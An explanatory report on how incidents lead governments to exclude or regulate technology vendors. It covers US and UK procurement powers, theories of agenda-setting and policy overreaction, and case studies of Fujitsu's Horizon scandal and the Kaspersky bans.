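# How single incidents change government purchasing and regulation of technology vendors

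## How governments buy technology and how they stop

A technology company can lose its government business after an incident, meaning a publicly known failure, breach or act of misconduct tied to a named vendor. An incident can also lead to new rules for the whole industry, or change nothing. In September 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, without publishing proof that anyone had spied through it. In 2023 hackers with links to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the mail of senior US officials, but their agencies kept using Microsoft.

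Such different outcomes raise the questions of how fast governments react, whether the reaction fits the risk, and who gains when a vendor loses the work. The answers depend partly on the law. Officials can use some powers in a day and tell the vendor afterwards. Others require weeks of notice and reply, and most powers apply only when officials make particular findings against particular kinds of company.

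### How agencies buy

US federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) puts the total for unclassified contracts at $808 billion, with 64.5% from the Defense Department. The split between defense and civilian buyers matters because several of the legal powers apply to only one of the two groups.

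A contracting officer, the official who may sign for the government, announces what the agency needs, compares the offers and awards the contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal buying, the winner must be a "responsible" contractor, roughly one with the means and the integrity to do the work. FAR's *Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility* (2026) also requires the officer to check the System for Award Management, a public database that includes the names of excluded companies, once when the offers come in and again immediately before the award.

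For common products, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, negotiates prices and conditions with a vendor once, and agencies then place orders under that contract, called a schedule. Agencies have access to over $52 billion of goods and services a year this way, according to GSA's *Restoring Common Sense to Government Acquisition* (2026). Since April 2025 GSA has also signed 17 government-wide technology agreements under its OneGov program, with vendors including Microsoft and discounts of up to 90%. A vendor that loses its schedule contract loses many customers at once, and this can happen without any incident. In fiscal 2025 GSA ended about 1,600 such contracts in a clean-up that targeted low sales, non-compliance and duplication.

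Before an agency can use a product it has bought, an agency official must authorize the information system that will use it, and in doing so accepts the risk. For cloud services, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) does much of the checking once and certifies the service. Each agency then decides whether the service, with the agency's own settings and data, is acceptable for the job. After an incident, an agency can withdraw its authorization or FedRAMP can withdraw its certification, and either can stop the use of a product without changing the contract. FedRAMP also withdraws certification from providers that fail to answer its messages. In a July 2026 test, FedRAMP counted 652 cloud services that responded and 10 that did not.

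Much of the government's technology reaches it indirectly. The prime contractor, the company that signs with the agency, buys software and cloud capacity from other companies, which have their own suppliers. Small businesses alone received $91.1 billion in federal subcontracts in fiscal 2025, according to GSA. A vendor banned from direct contracts can still supply the government through prime contractors unless the legal authority for the ban also binds those contractors.

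The simplest way for an agency to stop buying from a vendor is to decline the next option on a contract, since many contracts run for a year with options for more. This requires no accusation against the vendor. An agency can also end a contract early. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, distinguishes termination for default, which requires the government to show a material breach, from termination for convenience, which requires no fault but entitles the vendor to its costs and a reasonable profit on the work done. Declining an option or terminating a contract affects only that contract. Other agencies can keep buying the vendor's products, and contractors can keep using them in their own federal work. Exclusion, a government act that stops agencies or contractors from buying or using a vendor's products, requires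 a stronger power.

### Suspension and debarment

The oldest general power is in subpart 9.4 of the FAR. An agency's suspending and debarring official can bar a company from new federal contracts, temporarily during an investigation (suspension) or for a fixed term (debarment). The decision applies across the executive branch, except at agencies whose heads give a compelling reason in writing to keep dealing with the company.

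An official can suspend a company on "adequate evidence" of a listed cause if the official judges that the government must act immediately to protect itself. An indictment counts as adequate evidence. Debarment requires a conviction or a civil judgment or, without either, a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct is more likely than not. The listed causes include contract fraud, bribery, false statements, tax evasion and a history of failing to perform, but not a security breach. To suspend a hacked company, an official would have to find a false statement or a serious contract violation behind the hack, or use a catch-all for any other cause serious enough to put the company's present responsibility in doubt.

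A suspended vendor learns of the suspension once it is in force, and then has 30 days to argue against it. Before debarring a vendor, an agency sends a notice of proposed debarment and gives the vendor 30 days to reply, but under the FAR the vendor is ineligible for new contracts as soon as debarment is proposed. A suspension lapses after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, though prosecutors can ask for six more months. Debarment should generally not exceed three years.

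Existing contracts with an excluded company may continue, but the agency may not extend them, add new work or order more than the guaranteed minimum unless its head finds compelling reasons. Prime contractors may not sign subcontracts above $45,000 with an excluded company, except for commercially available off-the-shelf items. That exception covers much of what a software company sells.

The FAR allows these measures "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment." Town's *Ours Is to Reason Why*, a study of why debarment systems exist, traces this idea to an 1884 statute that required the government to award contracts only to responsible bidders, and identifies the test that grew out of it as one of *present* responsibility. The official judges the company as it is now, considering whether it reported the misconduct itself, cooperated, disciplined the people involved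 and changed its controls. A company that has convincingly fixed its problems may remain eligible, sometimes under an administrative agreement that lets it keep selling under close government monitoring.

The principle also has a procedural basis. Punishment ordinarily comes after a hearing, with a high standard of proof, while a suspension comes before one, on thin evidence, so it is easier to defend as a buyer's precaution than as a penalty. The World Bank, by contrast, openly uses debarment as a deterrent, to raise the economic cost of corruption, as Town notes. The FAR has moved in the opposite direction, from calling suspension and debarment "sanctions" in an older version to calling them "remedies" in the current text, though a company that loses three years of federal sales may still experience the loss as punishment.

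### Cybersecurity directives

When the problem is a flaw in a product rather than a vendor's conduct, the government usually orders the agencies that use the product to act. Section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, gives this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who exercises it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A binding operational directive is a compulsory instruction to civilian agencies. An emergency directive is faster and requires a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that substantially endangers an agency's information security. The Secretary must give reasons for an emergency directive, choose the least intrusive means and keep it in force for the shortest practicable period.

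Vendors have no formal role in this process, and the statute expressly does not require the Secretary to notify a private company before issuing a binding operational directive. Directives can take effect within days. They do not apply to national security systems or to the systems of the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, the largest federal buyer.

Most directives tell agencies to fix a product and keep using it. The emergency directives listed as examples in CISA's *Cybersecurity Governance* tell agencies to mitigate flaws in Microsoft Exchange, the Windows print spooler, VMware and Pulse Connect Secure. In February 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Public Notices*, CISA issued one on Cisco network equipment, and FedRAMP told certified cloud providers that they had to act on it too. The 2017 directive against Kaspersky used the same power much more harshly by telling agencies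 to remove the product.

Emergency directives can stay in force for years, although the statute describes a short period. CISA retired ten of them together in January 2026, the oldest from 2019. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that agencies had finished the work or that a standing directive on known exploited flaws now covered it.

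### Bans written into statute

Congress can name a company, or define a group of companies, and forbid agencies to buy from them. It doesn't have to make a finding or notify the vendor first. Congress puts many of these bans in the annual defense authorization act, which it usually passes in December, so a vendor that gets into trouble in January may have most of a year before a ban becomes law. Agencies often get more time after that to comply. The ban normally lasts until Congress changes it.

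Congress usually allows exceptions to its bans. A ban on certain drone companies in Defense Department contracts, printed in the U.S. Code, exempts counter-drone testing and intelligence work, and the Secretary of Defense can waive it by certifying the need in writing to the defense committees. The Constitution also forbids Congress to pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial. Lawyers defending a ban on one vendor therefore argue that its purpose is to protect the buyer, which is also the purpose the FAR gives for suspension.

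### The two supply chain statutes

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that buying from a source endangers government systems. The finding allows the government to exclude that source. Two statutes provide for these designations, and their differences matter to vendors.

The broader authority is section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, which dates from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The head of any executive agency may use it. In the ordinary procedure, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action, the agency notifies the vendor, and the vendor has 30 days to respond. The agency head must then determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must inform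 Congress. This procedure takes more than a month.

If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, they can make the determination and exclude the vendor immediately, giving it notice and a chance to reply "as soon as practicable" afterwards. The agency head must review each determination every year and may not exclude a vendor solely because it is foreign-owned. This exclusion power expires at the end of 2033.

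The older power, section 3252 of title 10, belongs to the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and covers only national security systems and their components. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* calls for the same written finding of necessity and a notice to Congress, but no advance notice to the vendor. A secretary may also withhold the reasons for an exclusion after finding that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. In that case, the vendor cannot challenge the exclusion in a bid protest before GAO or in federal court. Until December 2024, the secretary first needed a joint recommendation from two senior Pentagon officials, based on a risk assessment by the department's intelligence chief. Congress removed that step, and the secretary now only has to consult procurement or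 other relevant officials.

Section 3252 defines risk by what "an adversary" may do to a system, while section 4713 defines it by what "any person" may do. This small difference in wording can matter a great deal, as the AI company Anthropic found in 2026. A California court rejected its designation under section 3252. A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld its exclusion under section 4713, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, the computer industry's trade association. Vendors can challenge an exclusion under section 4713 only in that court. They must file within 60 days of receiving notice, according to the court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

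The 2018 act also created a slower route to a wider ban. An interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, assesses a source, notifies it and recommends an order, which the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence can issue for the agencies in their charge. The first such order came only in 2025. Mayer Brown explains that contractors must check the federal database at least every three months, report any use of the excluded product in their federal work within three business days, and pass the same duties down to every tier of subcontractor. Contractors may still use the product in work unrelated to the government, and may ask for a waiver.

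### Lists and orders that reach private buyers

Two further US powers began with worries about foreign telecoms equipment and reach well past government purchasing. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC adds an item only when Congress, the Commerce Department or a national security body has already found such a risk, and the act provides for no hearing at the FCC beforehand. Sixty days after the listing, telecoms carriers may no longer spend federal subsidies on the item. Under rules from November 2022, the FCC also refuses to approve new models of listed equipment, and companies cannot lawfully sell them to anyone in the country without approval.

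An executive order of May 2019 lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies owned, controlled or directed by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia, if it finds that the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk. The department sends the company an initial determination, allows 30 days for a reply, and aims to finish within 180 days of opening the review. The process is slower than a suspension, but it can lead to a nationwide ban on sales. The department issued its first such ban in 2024, against Kaspersky. The order would not cover a domestic vendor with the same security record.

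### The UK debarment list

The United Kingdom set up its own system in the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. A government minister may investigate a supplier and add it to a central debarment list after finding that one of the act's grounds applies and that the circumstances behind it are continuing or likely to recur. Public bodies must exclude a supplier if a mandatory ground applies, such as a conviction for bribery or fraud. If the ground is discretionary, such as poor performance on earlier contracts or a threat to national security, the buyer generally decides for itself.

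The supplier gets eight working days' notice before it is listed, and during that time it can ask a court to suspend the listing. Events more than five years old generally no longer count. For the second finding, the minister considers much the same question as an American debarring official. That finding reflects a change in European law, from which the British rules derive. Town describes how the European Union at first excluded convicted companies regardless of later reform, but from 2014 let them show "self-cleaning" by paying compensation, cooperating with investigators and taking measures to prevent a repeat.

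### Four measures of a reaction

Governments can act against a vendor in so many ways that saying one "banned" a vendor doesn't convey much. Four measures make their reactions comparable. These measures describe what the government did, so the harm done by the incident needs separate evidence.

Reaction time is the number of days from public disclosure of an incident to the first binding government action in response. Emergency directives and suspensions count as binding actions, but speeches, hearings and threats do not. An act of Congress counts on the day it becomes law, even if agencies have another year to comply. The measure can understate how long officials took to respond, because they may have known about a flaw for months before the public did.

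Severity is how much the vendor loses from the government's action. It loses little from an order to patch a product or report on its use, and more from a stop on new awards, although existing contracts continue. Removing products that agencies have already installed is harsher, and banning sales to private customers is harsher still. The harshest steps tend to involve the longest procedures, so a government may have to choose between speed and severity, but the urgent route in section 4713 shows that the law does not always require that choice.

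Government responses vary in how many vendors they affect. A suspension applies to one company and any affiliates the agency names. A ban on all suppliers from one country is broader. A sector-wide rule is the broadest, because it responds to an incident at one vendor by placing a requirement on every vendor of that kind.

The duration of a government action runs from the day it takes effect to the day it lapses or the government withdraws it. The legal term is a poor guide to this duration. A company can end a three-year debarment early by showing new ownership or new evidence, and an emergency directive can remain in force long after agencies have complied with it.

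## Why one incident can outweigh a long record

A vendor that has served a government for decades can lose the business after a single incident, while another can keep its contracts through a failure that lasts for years. Legal powers explain little of this difference, because officials often have a power and don't use it. Officials always face more problems than they can deal with, so an incident usually has to get their attention before the vendor faces any consequences.

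Since the 1980s, scholars have studied how events attract that attention. Their evidence comes mainly from disasters, federal budgets, transport and health policy, and pollution scares. Little of it concerns software or government suppliers, so applying their ideas to vendors takes some guesswork.

### Sudden events

The political scientist John Kingdon used "focusing event" to mean an event that suddenly puts an issue on the agenda, the short list of problems officials are seriously working on. Thomas Birkland, who has tested the idea extensively, adds that such an event gives advocates better material for arguments they were already making.

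Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or points to greater harm to come, with the harm falling on a particular place or group of people. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. This matters because officials and companies who hear of a problem first can settle it quietly or prepare a defense.

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony to Congress to track how attention changed after each event. The damage alone did not explain the results. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to Congress with measures to reduce future losses. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and the hearings focused more on relief for the victims. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the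 tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant produced much less agreement. Opponents of nuclear power saw it as proof of the danger, while supporters pointed out that the reactor's containment had held. The regulator tightened its rules, but Congress stayed divided.

This suggests that a failure that becomes public in a single day, with identifiable victims and organized critics, is more dangerous to a vendor than a larger one that emerges slowly. But the definition fits technology incidents imperfectly. A vendor and its customers' security staff often know of a breach well before the public does, and breaches have become so common that few count as rare. The 2023 Microsoft email breach was sudden, harmful and highly visible, yet the agencies stayed with Microsoft. Birkland's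 criteria help explain which events get attention, but not whether the buyer has an alternative. Birkland and Schwaeble, in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, also caution that focusing events work differently across periods and fields.

### Problems, ready-made policies and openings

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) rests largely on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. It describes three processes that run mostly independently. Statistics, complaints or a crisis lead officials to see some conditions as problems. Specialists develop proposals, often for years and whether or not anyone has asked for them. Politics changes with elections, new appointments and the public mood. A policy changes when the three come together in a brief opening, which Kingdon called a policy window, and someone who has been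 promoting a proposal attaches it to a current problem.

On this account, the solution often exists before the incident. The consequences for a vendor may therefore depend on which proposals officials and legislators already have available. For example, the US government responded to the 2020 breach of the software company SolarWinds with security requirements that specialists had been developing for years. If nobody has a proposal ready, attention can fade before anyone writes one.

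Kingdon doubted that an event could do much by itself. A course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare summarizes his finding that crises influenced transport policy more than health policy, partly because the harm was more visible and concentrated. A plane crash kills many people in one place, while most failures of medical care happen to one patient at a time. Kingdon also found that powerful symbols and officials' personal experiences mostly strengthened concerns that people already had. This suggests that an incident should do the most damage to a vendor that officials already distrusted, such as a Russian antivirus company in 2017.

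An event can also coincide with a ready proposal and still change nothing. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, senators had a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers, but it failed in the Senate four months later. Kingdon would say the political conditions were missing, which is plausible. But whenever nothing changes, an analyst can conclude afterwards that one of the three processes wasn't ready, and readiness is hard to measure in advance. The theory can therefore help a vendor decide what to watch, but not estimate how likely a change is.

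### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most policies hardly change for years. A small group of officials, companies and specialists runs a field, and outsiders accept that group's account of how things are going. Contrary information accumulates, but few people act on it. When outsiders take an interest, they bring in other committees, agencies and courts, and they react to all the accumulated information at once. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

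One incident may outweigh a long record because almost nobody outside the buying agency was looking at that record, good or bad, beforehand. Once legislators and reporters do look, they start from the failure and may judge everything else by it.

The best-known evidence comes from budgets. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005) and earlier work, Jones and Baumgartner calculated the yearly change in each category of US federal spending since the 1940s, adjusted for inflation. Most changes were tiny, and there were fewer moderate changes and many more very large ones than in a bell curve, which is roughly the pattern to expect if officials adjusted spending in proportion to a steady flow of varied news. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen found in 2003 that the pattern was more extreme in final budgets than at earlier stages such as introducing a bill or holding a hearing. A single legislator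 can easily call attention to a vendor, but a binding act needs many people to agree, so officials go a long time without acting and then make large changes.

The theory implies that most vendor incidents bring no binding act and a few bring a drastic one. Maor and Tosun's *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response* describes the expected result as swings between underreaction and overreaction. But the budget data show only how often large changes happen, not what set off any particular one, and they cover spending categories much broader than a contract with one company. People can also credit an incident with a change that was already under way. US utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and in Baumgartner and Jones's history, the nuclear industry had lost its protected position years before the accident.

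### Cascades and overreaction

All of these accounts can hold even if the public is right about the danger. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied cases where the public might be wrong. Psychologists had shown that people judge a risk partly by how easily an example comes to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can spread through a society. Someone voices a fear, others repeat it, and each repetition makes the fear more familiar and so more believable.

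Kuran and Sunstein identified two motives that keep a cascade of public concern going. Some people lack information of their own and reasonably take other people's concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Activists and companies can start a cascade on purpose by publicizing a vivid case. One of the main examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a chemical dump. Residents' fears of illness became national news in 1978, and in 1980 Congress created the Superfund program to clean up toxic sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the scientific evidence of harm to the residents' health was much weaker than the public believed.

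The second motive probably applies strongly to government buyers. An official who keeps a suspect vendor may lose a career if the suspicion proves right, and gains little if it proves wrong. An accusation made without published proof could therefore drive a vendor out if enough officials took each other's caution as a sign that someone had seen the evidence. The theory does not predict which accusations will catch on, and most don't. A belief spread by a cascade may also be true. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that such campaigns sometimes do good, but proposed better insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and giving people an easily accessible database of scientific findings on risks.

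The political scientist Moshe Maor studies why officials overreact. *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) uses the finding that people trust their own intuitions too much to explain policies that do too much or come too soon. That account treats overreaction as a mistake, but Maor later argued that it can be deliberate. *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor, 2021) links deliberate over- and underreaction largely to leaders who are vulnerable to voters. A minister close to an election may prefer a ban that is too harsh to one that looks weak, or a symbolic measure if a real ban would disrupt public services.

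It is difficult to decide whether a reaction was excessive. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines overreaction as a policy whose costs, objective or perceived, bring no offsetting benefits, so judging whether a policy qualifies is partly a matter of interpretation. Maor's *Disproportionate policy response* includes opinion surveys, cost-benefit analysis and expert standards among the possible yardsticks, and these could easily give different results for the same ban. Officials also rarely have the data, when they act, to answer the separate statistical question of how far one incident should change a buyer's estimate of a vendor's risk.

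### Horizon

In 1999, the government-owned British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The supplier was the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, which had gained the contract by taking over the British firm ICL. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many branches, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when none was, but the Post Office still demanded payment and prosecuted many of those who could not explain the gap. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu's role in the Post Office scandal* reports about 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 2000 and 2015.

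Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. According to its timeline, subpostmasters formed an action group four months later. An attentive official could already have suspected the software, but by the magazine's account the public showed little interest. Birkland's criteria help to explain why. The harm was severe, but it came one branch at a time over many years, and the public and ministers never learned of it on the same day.

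On December 16, 2019, Mr Justice Fraser officially established the main facts about the software when he ruled in a case that 555 subpostmasters had brought against the Post Office. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, he found that the original version of Horizon "was not remotely robust" and that there was a material risk that the system had caused false shortfalls from 2000 to 2017. He also found that Fujitsu could change or delete a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing, and thought it likely that staff had used such powers about once a day over the life of the system.

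Public bodies kept buying from Fujitsu despite very strong evidence against it. South China Morning Post's *Japan's Fujitsu got billions from UK government despite Post Office scandal* reports that the tax authority and other bodies linked to the Treasury awarded the company £1.4 billion of contracts after the ruling. The government set up a public inquiry, which became statutory in 2021, but placed no restriction on Fujitsu.

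In the first week of January 2024, ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the subpostmasters' campaign. The story had been public for years, but the drama gave it characters and told it over four evenings, so millions of people took it in at about the same time. Computer Weekly wrote in *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026?* that the scandal then hit the public conscience "like a meteorite".

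In December 2023, weeks before the drama was broadcast, the board that advised ministers on compensation had recommended that the government overturn all the convictions. An election was due within about a year. Parliament passed a law quashing the convictions in May 2024, less than five months after the broadcast and fifteen years after the first reports. This is roughly what Kingdon would expect when a problem, a proposal and a political motive coincide.

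No comparable proposal existed for the supplier, Fujitsu. The UK's central debarment list did not open until February 2025, and departments depended on systems that Fujitsu ran. Fujitsu acted voluntarily. Paul Patterson, its European head, told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation, and Fujitsu wrote to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government, to say it would stop bidding for government work during the inquiry. Data Center Dynamics' *Fujitsu voluntarily not bidding for UK government contracts for the foreseeable future* reported that the minister responsible, Alex Burghart, said the pause did not cover extensions of existing contracts.

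A letter of February 6, 2024 set out further exceptions. Fujitsu could bid when an existing customer put its current work out to tender again, and it would "very carefully assess" requests from existing customers for something new. Computer Weekly also obtained a flow chart for staff handling bids during the pause. If the buyer was not an existing customer, staff were to check whether Fujitsu had a unique selling point. Patterson told MPs in January 2026 that the company had made no bids for new services to existing customers, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026). In his later *Letter from the Director of Fujitsu relating to government contract extensions* (2026), Patterson said Fujitsu had declined 49 tenders, none of them related to its existing contracts.

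Fujitsu's income from the UK public sector barely changed at first. It was £453 million in the year to April 2025, 1% more than the year before, according to City AM's *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal*, which used figures from the contract analysts Tussell. Its awards in this period included £300 million of work for the tax authority and £125 million for Northern Ireland's land registry. Patterson said that the contract extensions departments had granted since the pause would be worth about £500 million if they all ran to term. He said that the company hadn't wanted to extend the Horizon contract and did so at the request of the government and the Post Office. That contract now runs to March 2027, according to the notice for the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*. In June 2026 the Post Office had still not signed a contract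 for the replacement, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026).

Income is slow to show lost business because contracts signed before 2024 run for years, but there are signs of a real loss. A Fujitsu manager told staff in September 2024 that coverage of the scandal had cost the UK public sector business £50 million to £60 million in potential revenue, and Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office dropped the company from an IT services contract in July 2025. Fujitsu also bid to keep a customs support service in Northern Ireland, one of the exceptions it had allowed itself, and lost. However, the Business and Trade Committee's *16th Report* (2026) concluded that the company was "still growing its public sector revenues".

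Attention to Horizon rose sharply in January 2024, but people learned little new about the software. Later evidence has mostly concerned who knew about the faults, along with an earlier Post Office program called Capture. Some of that evidence was not new either. When MPs confronted Patterson in 2026 with a 2006 document on how Fujitsu handled errors in Horizon, he replied that Mr Justice Fraser had reviewed it in the 2019 case.

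The Horizon case supports the theories unevenly. Baumgartner and Jones describe the long quiet and sudden burst of attention well, but that attention reached Parliament without changing the purchasing budget. A cascade also occurred, as private companies kept their distance too, and the belief that spread was largely true. If Maor's terms apply, ministers were severe where action was popular and easy to carry out, and accepted a voluntary gesture where a ban would have disrupted tax collection and policing.

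More than seventeen years after the first reports, the British government has still taken no binding step to exclude Fujitsu. Compensation had passed £1.7 billion by October 2026 (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*, 2026). In July 2026, the business minister Blair McDougall wrote that Fujitsu's contribution would depend on the inquiry's second report (McDougall, *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation*, 2026). That month, MPs asked why Fujitsu had places on large purchasing frameworks, which are lists of approved suppliers (Stotles, *Procurement Monthly*, 2026).

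A minister who now wanted to put Fujitsu on the debarment list would have a weak case. The prosecutions ended around 2015, which probably makes them too old to count. Patterson has also told MPs that the company replaced its UK management and hired an outside firm to reform its ethics training. Those changes would help Fujitsu argue that the misconduct is unlikely to recur. The delay has given the company a better legal defense than it would have had in 2009.

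## Bans on a single vendor

Fujitsu kept most of its public contracts even after a British judge had established the faults in Horizon, but other vendors have lost theirs without any such finding. The US government excluded Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE mainly because it feared what the Russian and Chinese governments could make them do. In both cases the restrictions first covered only some agencies and later extended to private customers. Kaspersky was far cheaper to remove. Federal agencies held less than $54,000 of active Kaspersky licenses in September 2017, while small American phone companies needed about $5 billion to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment.

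### Suspicion of Kaspersky

Eugene Kaspersky founded Kaspersky Lab in 1997 and ran it from Moscow. By 2017 its technology had more than 400 million users. An antivirus program can open almost every file on a computer and send suspicious files to its maker for analysis. Someone who controlled the maker could therefore use the program to copy documents, or make it ignore a particular piece of malware.

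The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's chronology in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018) starts with a Senate hearing on March 30, 2017, where Senator Marco Rubio referred to a "long history" of published reports linking the company to Russian security services. If the reports went back that far, they don't explain why Kaspersky drew attention in 2017. The most likely explanation is that Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election, rather than anything Kaspersky did, led Congress to look hard for Russian threats.

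On May 11, six heads of intelligence agencies told the Senate that they would not be comfortable with Kaspersky software on their own computers. They may have had secret evidence, but an official in another department had only their answer to rely on. Kuran and Sunstein describe cascades that start this way.

The first practical step came on July 11, 103 days after Rubio's hearing. GSA dropped Kaspersky from its information technology schedule, and NASA dropped it from a purchasing program that other agencies also use. Nextgov/FCW's *Kaspersky axed from governmentwide contracts* (2017) reports that the White House, GSA and intelligence agencies had reviewed the company beforehand. In a Reuters story that Fortune ran as *Kaspersky Lab Says It's a Pawn in the Game* (2017), the company blamed the rivalry between the United States and Russia. The removals closed the easiest ways to buy the software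 but did not affect copies that agencies already had.

### The September 2017 directive

Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security on July 18 to offer help with any investigation. The department replied in August that it would be in touch. He next heard from it on September 13, when Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, ordered civilian agencies to remove his products.

CISA's directive *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to report which Kaspersky products they had and 60 days to write a removal plan. They had to start carrying out the plan on day 90, then report every 30 days until they finished. Fortune (2017) described day 90 as the deadline for complete removal, a common misreading. The directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, or Kaspersky's training and threat intelligence services.

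Duke published her reasons. Antivirus software has unusually deep access to a computer, and Kaspersky's sent user data to servers in Russia or accessible from there. Russian law let the security service, the FSB, demand help from companies and intercept traffic on Russian networks. Company officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and the founder had graduated from an institute sponsored by the KGB. Duke did not accuse the company of wrongdoing, but wrote that the risks existed whether or not anyone had already misused the products. She added that classified information supported her decision. She rejected debarment because it would have left software that was already installed in place.

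The agencies' reports supported her on that last point. Jeanette Manfra, the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, gave the early results on November 14 at a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, published as *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2018). Of 102 agencies, 96 had replied, and about 15% of those had found Kaspersky products. She believed that most of the software had come bundled with other purchases, such as new computers. NASA had no record of ever buying it separately, yet had removed it from a small number of machines since 2013. Agencies that got the software this way would be unlikely to notice its removal from a purchasing list.

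Manfra also told the hearing that the department had no "conclusive evidence" of breaches, according to The Register's *US Homeland Security says hardly any Kaspersky software left on federal networks* (2017). In early October, before the hearing, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Russian hackers used Kaspersky software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying. Schneier (2017), a security expert, noted in his blog post *Yet Another Russian Hack of the NSA* that the story relied on unnamed sources and contained no evidence, but he doubted that the company could survive it.

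Kaspersky Lab (2017) confirmed part of the story after an internal investigation. In 2014 its software had detected NSA hacking tools on a user's computer and uploaded an archive that also held four documents with classification markings. The company said its chief executive had the archive deleted within days and nobody outside received it. It also said the user had switched off the antivirus to install pirated software and had picked up a backdoor, so other intruders could have taken the files. Nobody has published proof of either version. Even by the company's account, its product had sent American secrets to Kaspersky's staff while working normally, which was the kind of access that worried Duke. The story came out three weeks after her directive, so its publication could not have prompted the directive, although officials may have known of the case earlier.

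Kaspersky sent a long rebuttal on November 10, and its lawyers met officials on November 29. Duke upheld the directive unchanged on December 6, 84 days after issuing it. The company got notice and a chance to respond only after its customers had begun checking their systems for its software.

### Congress and the courts

Congress was already preparing a broader ban. In the summer the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed one for the Defense Department alone. Senator Jeanne Shaheen then introduced an amendment covering every agency, and a version of it became section 1634 of the defense authorization act, which President Trump signed on December 12, 2017. From October 1, 2018, no part of the federal government could use Kaspersky hardware, software or services, including those that Kaspersky had supplied only "in part". The ban had no end date, and unlike the directive, it covered military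 and intelligence systems. The Pentagon said it had already searched its systems and found none of the listed products. Its Defense Security Service gave contractors 90 days to remove Kaspersky products from their classified systems, according to *DSS Directs Federal Government Contractors to Stop Using Products*, a note by the law firm Taft.

The statute made the directive almost impossible to challenge. Kaspersky sued over the directive on December 18, and the government replied that winning would not help the company, because the new law would still bar agencies from buying its products. Kaspersky then sued over the law itself, and the district court dismissed both suits on May 30, 2018. A wider ban can thus shield a narrower one from review, even if officials imposed the narrower one through a doubtful procedure.

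Kaspersky Lab challenged the law under the Constitution's prohibition of bills of attainder. In its complaint, the company pointed out that no court had convicted it or made an adverse finding against it. The government conceded that Congress had singled out one company, so the judges had to decide only whether the ban was a punishment. The D.C. Circuit rejected the company's argument on November 30, 2018, in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*.

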